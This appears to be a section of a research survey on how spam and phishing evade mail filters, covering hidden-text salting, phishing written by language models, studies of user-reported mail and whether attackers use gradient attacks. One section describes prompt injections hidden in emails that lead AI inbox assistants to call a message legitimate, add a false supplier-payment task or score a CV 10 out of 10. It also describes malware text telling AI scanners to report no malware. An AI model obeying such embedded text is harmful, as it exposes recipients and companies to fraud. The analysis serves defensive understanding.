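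Wescott's remark is useful because security companies have little commercial reason to play down a threat. But it is limited evidence, because a company can easily see how its own filter handled a message but not how other companies' filters did. The hidden text could certainly affect a word-counting classifier, because a novel contains far more words than Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks needed. Against a language model, a long hidden text might instead make the phishing a tiny part of the input, or push it past the point where the program cuts off the text it sends to the model.

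Barracuda, another email security company, found salting on a larger scale. It counted over a million salted phishing emails about online shopping between April and mid-July 2026, according to *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (Antipov, 2026). The senders hid harmless words by shrinking the visible area of the message, placing the words outside it, or putting them between the visible lines in zero-size type.

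Barracuda argues that conventional filters have long been able to expose hidden text, whereas most AI-based filters treat visible and hidden words alike. This is plausible for a program that simply passes the message's source code to a language model, but Rspamd's plugin and Microsoft's filter, which also use AI, can both work from the visible text. Antipov reports no Barracuda test comparing the two kinds of filter, so the company's assertion is the only support for its claim about most AI-based filters.

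A filter that compares the visible text with the complete text can also use the difference as evidence. Many legitimate newsletters contain some hidden text, such as the preview line that a mail program shows beside the subject, but hidden text as long as a novel is much more suspicious.

### Instructions for the filter or for the reader's assistant

Unlike a hidden newsletter, a prompt injection contains instructions, but in an email these may be meant for an assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox rather than for the spam filter. That assistant usually reads the message only after the filter has delivered it.

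Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a case of this kind that Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and had a favourable spam rating. Its text included the password to an encrypted attachment, which a filter can't easily open. Hidden instructions could then make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent.

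The sender's domain and the locked attachment got this email past the filter. The injection played no part in this and was there to make the recipient more likely to open the message, so it is not an evasion attack in the sense used for spam filters. A single email can still contain text intended for both the filter and the assistant.

Barracuda's other examples also have targets beyond the filter. In one, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details, which could lead an employee to pay the attacker. In another, a job applicant's CV included an instruction for a screening program to give the applicant 10 out of 10. Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and he gives no figure for how often an assistant followed the instructions.

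A clearer precedent for instructions aimed at security software comes from malware. According to IT Brew, the security company Check Point reported in June 2025 on malicious software containing text that told AI-based scanners to answer that they had found no malware. A spammer could try the same on a mail filter that uses a language model.

Injections spelled out in tag characters were probably rare in the mail that Microsoft examined. Before February 2026, its rule mostly found harmless uses of these characters, and the sample from the surge contained only split words. But the rule would have missed injections hidden in other ways, including four that Barracuda lists as common: comments in the message's code, text made invisible by its formatting, encoded data and zero-width characters.

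The two targets also call for different measurements. An attack on a filter is measured by how many more messages reach the inbox with the injection than without it, and an attack on an assistant by how many more recipients click, reply or pay. A company that counts all emails with hidden instructions together, whichever system they target, can't tell its customers whether their spam filter is at risk.

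### Spam written by language models

Individual cases show that spammers use language models. According to TNW, the security company Fortra reported on the loan campaign in September 2025, when its senders were using AI-generated phishing to target applicants for US Small Business Administration loans. TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks phishing scam which used AI-generated code to trick users* describes another campaign, in which Microsoft believed a language model had written the code that hid a harmful payload in an image file. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, flagged the code's long-winded names and generic comments. These traits suggest a language model, but a person can write code that way too, and the evidence concerned the code, not the wording of the email.

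Cases like these can't show what share of spam a language model wrote. To estimate that, researchers can run a program that recognises machine-written text over a large sample and correct the result for the program's errors:

s = (q − f) / (t − f)

Here, s is the true share of spam written by AI, q is the share of spam that the program flags as AI-written, t is the share of AI-written messages that it flags, and f is the share of human-written messages that it flags by mistake.

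A reported share of AI-written spam means little without the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20% of a spam sample and recognises 80% of the AI-written messages. If it wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones, the true share is (20 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 20%. If it wrongly flags 10%, the true share is 10 / 70, or about 14%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the result is compatible with no AI-written spam in the sample.

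Researchers can estimate f from spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people or simple templates produced nearly all of it. But spam written by people may have changed since then. The rate t is harder to estimate. Researchers can generate test emails, but they don't know which models and prompts spammers use, or how much spammers edit the results. Spammers can also disguise machine-written text, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes.

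The result also depends on how researchers sample and count messages. If they count every message, one campaign that sends a million copies of an AI-written email can dominate the result. If they count distinct texts, the same campaign may count once, or up to a million times if the model rewords every copy. A sample that contains only spam caught by a filter leaves out the AI-written messages that got through.

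Even an accurate estimate of how much spam is written with language models would not show that the models help spam get past filters. Spammers may use them mainly to save time or to write in a language they don't speak well. To measure an effect on delivery, researchers would need to compare how often filters miss AI-written spam with how often they miss comparable spam written by people.

### Mail that users reported

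Security companies' figures on evasion mostly describe spam they detected, so they can misrepresent how common each method is. Suppose spammers send 10,000 messages with invisible characters and 10,000 with careful rewording, and a filter catches 99% of the first group and 50% of the second. The company finds 9,900 messages with invisible characters and 5,000 reworded ones, so invisible characters appear to be about twice as common. Yet only 100 messages with invisible characters reached the inbox, compared with 5,000 reworded ones.

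Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied mail that filters had missed. They worked with a large travel technology company that also oversees email security for four other companies. Together the five receive over 60 million emails a month. Commercial filters stop 17% of these, and employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages as suspicious. Experts label each reported message malicious, spam or legitimate.

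Between January and October 2024, the experts labelled 5,181 reported messages malicious. The table shows some of their features, which can overlap.

| Feature | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No link or other web content | 2,572 | 49.6% |
| Link to a working phishing page | 1,551 | 29.9% |
| Many line breaks and a long random text after the request | At least 270 | 5.2% |
| QR code containing a malformed web address | 35 | 0.7% |

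The random text is a simple good-word attack, with the extra words placed further down the page where the recipient may not look. It appeared in only about one in 20 of the messages. The largest group of messages had no link for the filter to check, and these were often the first step in a fraud, such as a plain message about an overdue bill. A text classifier is especially important for such mail, but the wording may be so close to that of a genuine payment reminder that the sender doesn't need to disguise anything.

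All the reported messages had also passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Many of the senders' other precautions protected the phishing page rather than the email. Of 1,267 messages that led to password-stealing pages, 943 (74.4%) used Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service for blocking automated visitors, to keep out security scanners. The typical phishing domain was about 24 days old when the email arrived, perhaps because filters distrust very new domains.

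Boulila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which technique got a message through, because they had no access to the filters' internal workings. The 5.2% figure also doesn't show that random text works. If 5% of all phishing sent to these companies contained such text, it made almost no difference. If only 1% did, messages with random text were more than five times as likely as others to get through and be reported. To find out, researchers would need to count how many of the phishing messages blocked by the filters contained random text.

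The evidence is stronger for the malformed QR codes because the researchers tested them. A phone's camera would ignore the stray characters and open the link. In April 2024, two of three leading email security products failed to extract the link and rated the messages benign, though both can now read such codes. As with invisible characters, the attack worked because the filter and the recipient's device interpreted the same message differently.

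User reports don't include phishing that fooled everyone who received it. Employees may also be best at spotting fake versions of their own company's login page, which could be one reason why 73.3% of the messages with working phishing pages imitated the five companies' own pages. The study left out advertising and other ordinary spam, which made up 61.3% of the reports, so it offers little guidance on how that kind of mail gets past filters.

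Reports also do not reliably show whether a filter is improving. The experts confirmed an average of 885 malicious messages a month in the last ten months of 2023 and 518 a month in the first ten months of 2024. The number may have fallen because the filters caught more, attackers sent less, or employees reported fewer of the messages they saw.

### Whether attackers use the researchers' methods

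Many laboratory attacks use gradients or thousands of queries. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, for signs that criminals do the same. They found no incident that involved gradients or the kind of adversarial example studied in research.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports on data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts had to examine by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. The paper includes screenshots of 100 of these pages.

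*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later described the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. That overstates the result, since the detector couldn't classify them with confidence and passed them to people for a decision. The sample also consists of websites, selected because they were hard for one company's model to classify. It can't show how often spammers use each trick in email, or what was on the pages that the detector classified as safe with high confidence.

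A 2021 contest provides some evidence about why attackers might prefer simple methods. Teams tried to get phishing pages past a set of detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winner submitted last. Saving 288 queries may not be worth the extra time to a criminal.

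Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research rarely accounts for this cost. Of 1,549 papers presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured the cost of human effort.

They also describe Facebook's spam detection system. Its early layers are designed to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach, and the system doesn't respond immediately. An attacker trying to learn the model's weaknesses would first have to get past the earlier layers, and would then receive slow and indirect feedback.

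Evidence from other fields is harder to apply to mail. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and others to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such a detector. Spammers have an easier task because they can send test messages to their own accounts.

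The lack of recorded cases is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A message looks much the same whether its sender found the wording with a gradient, by testing or by guessing, so a company that catches it usually can't tell which method was used. Staff may not be looking for the difference either. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* cites a 2022 survey in which only 28.7% of machine-learning practitioners reported knowing about adversarial machine learning, though the figure for email security teams could differ. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

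Attackers have little reason to pay for a more sophisticated method if they can get enough mail through by using a trusted sending service, making a plain request for payment or hiding text in the message. The methods they choose are evidence of which ones are cheapest to use against current filters. If providers made the simple methods less profitable, spammers might find the laboratory attacks worth the effort.
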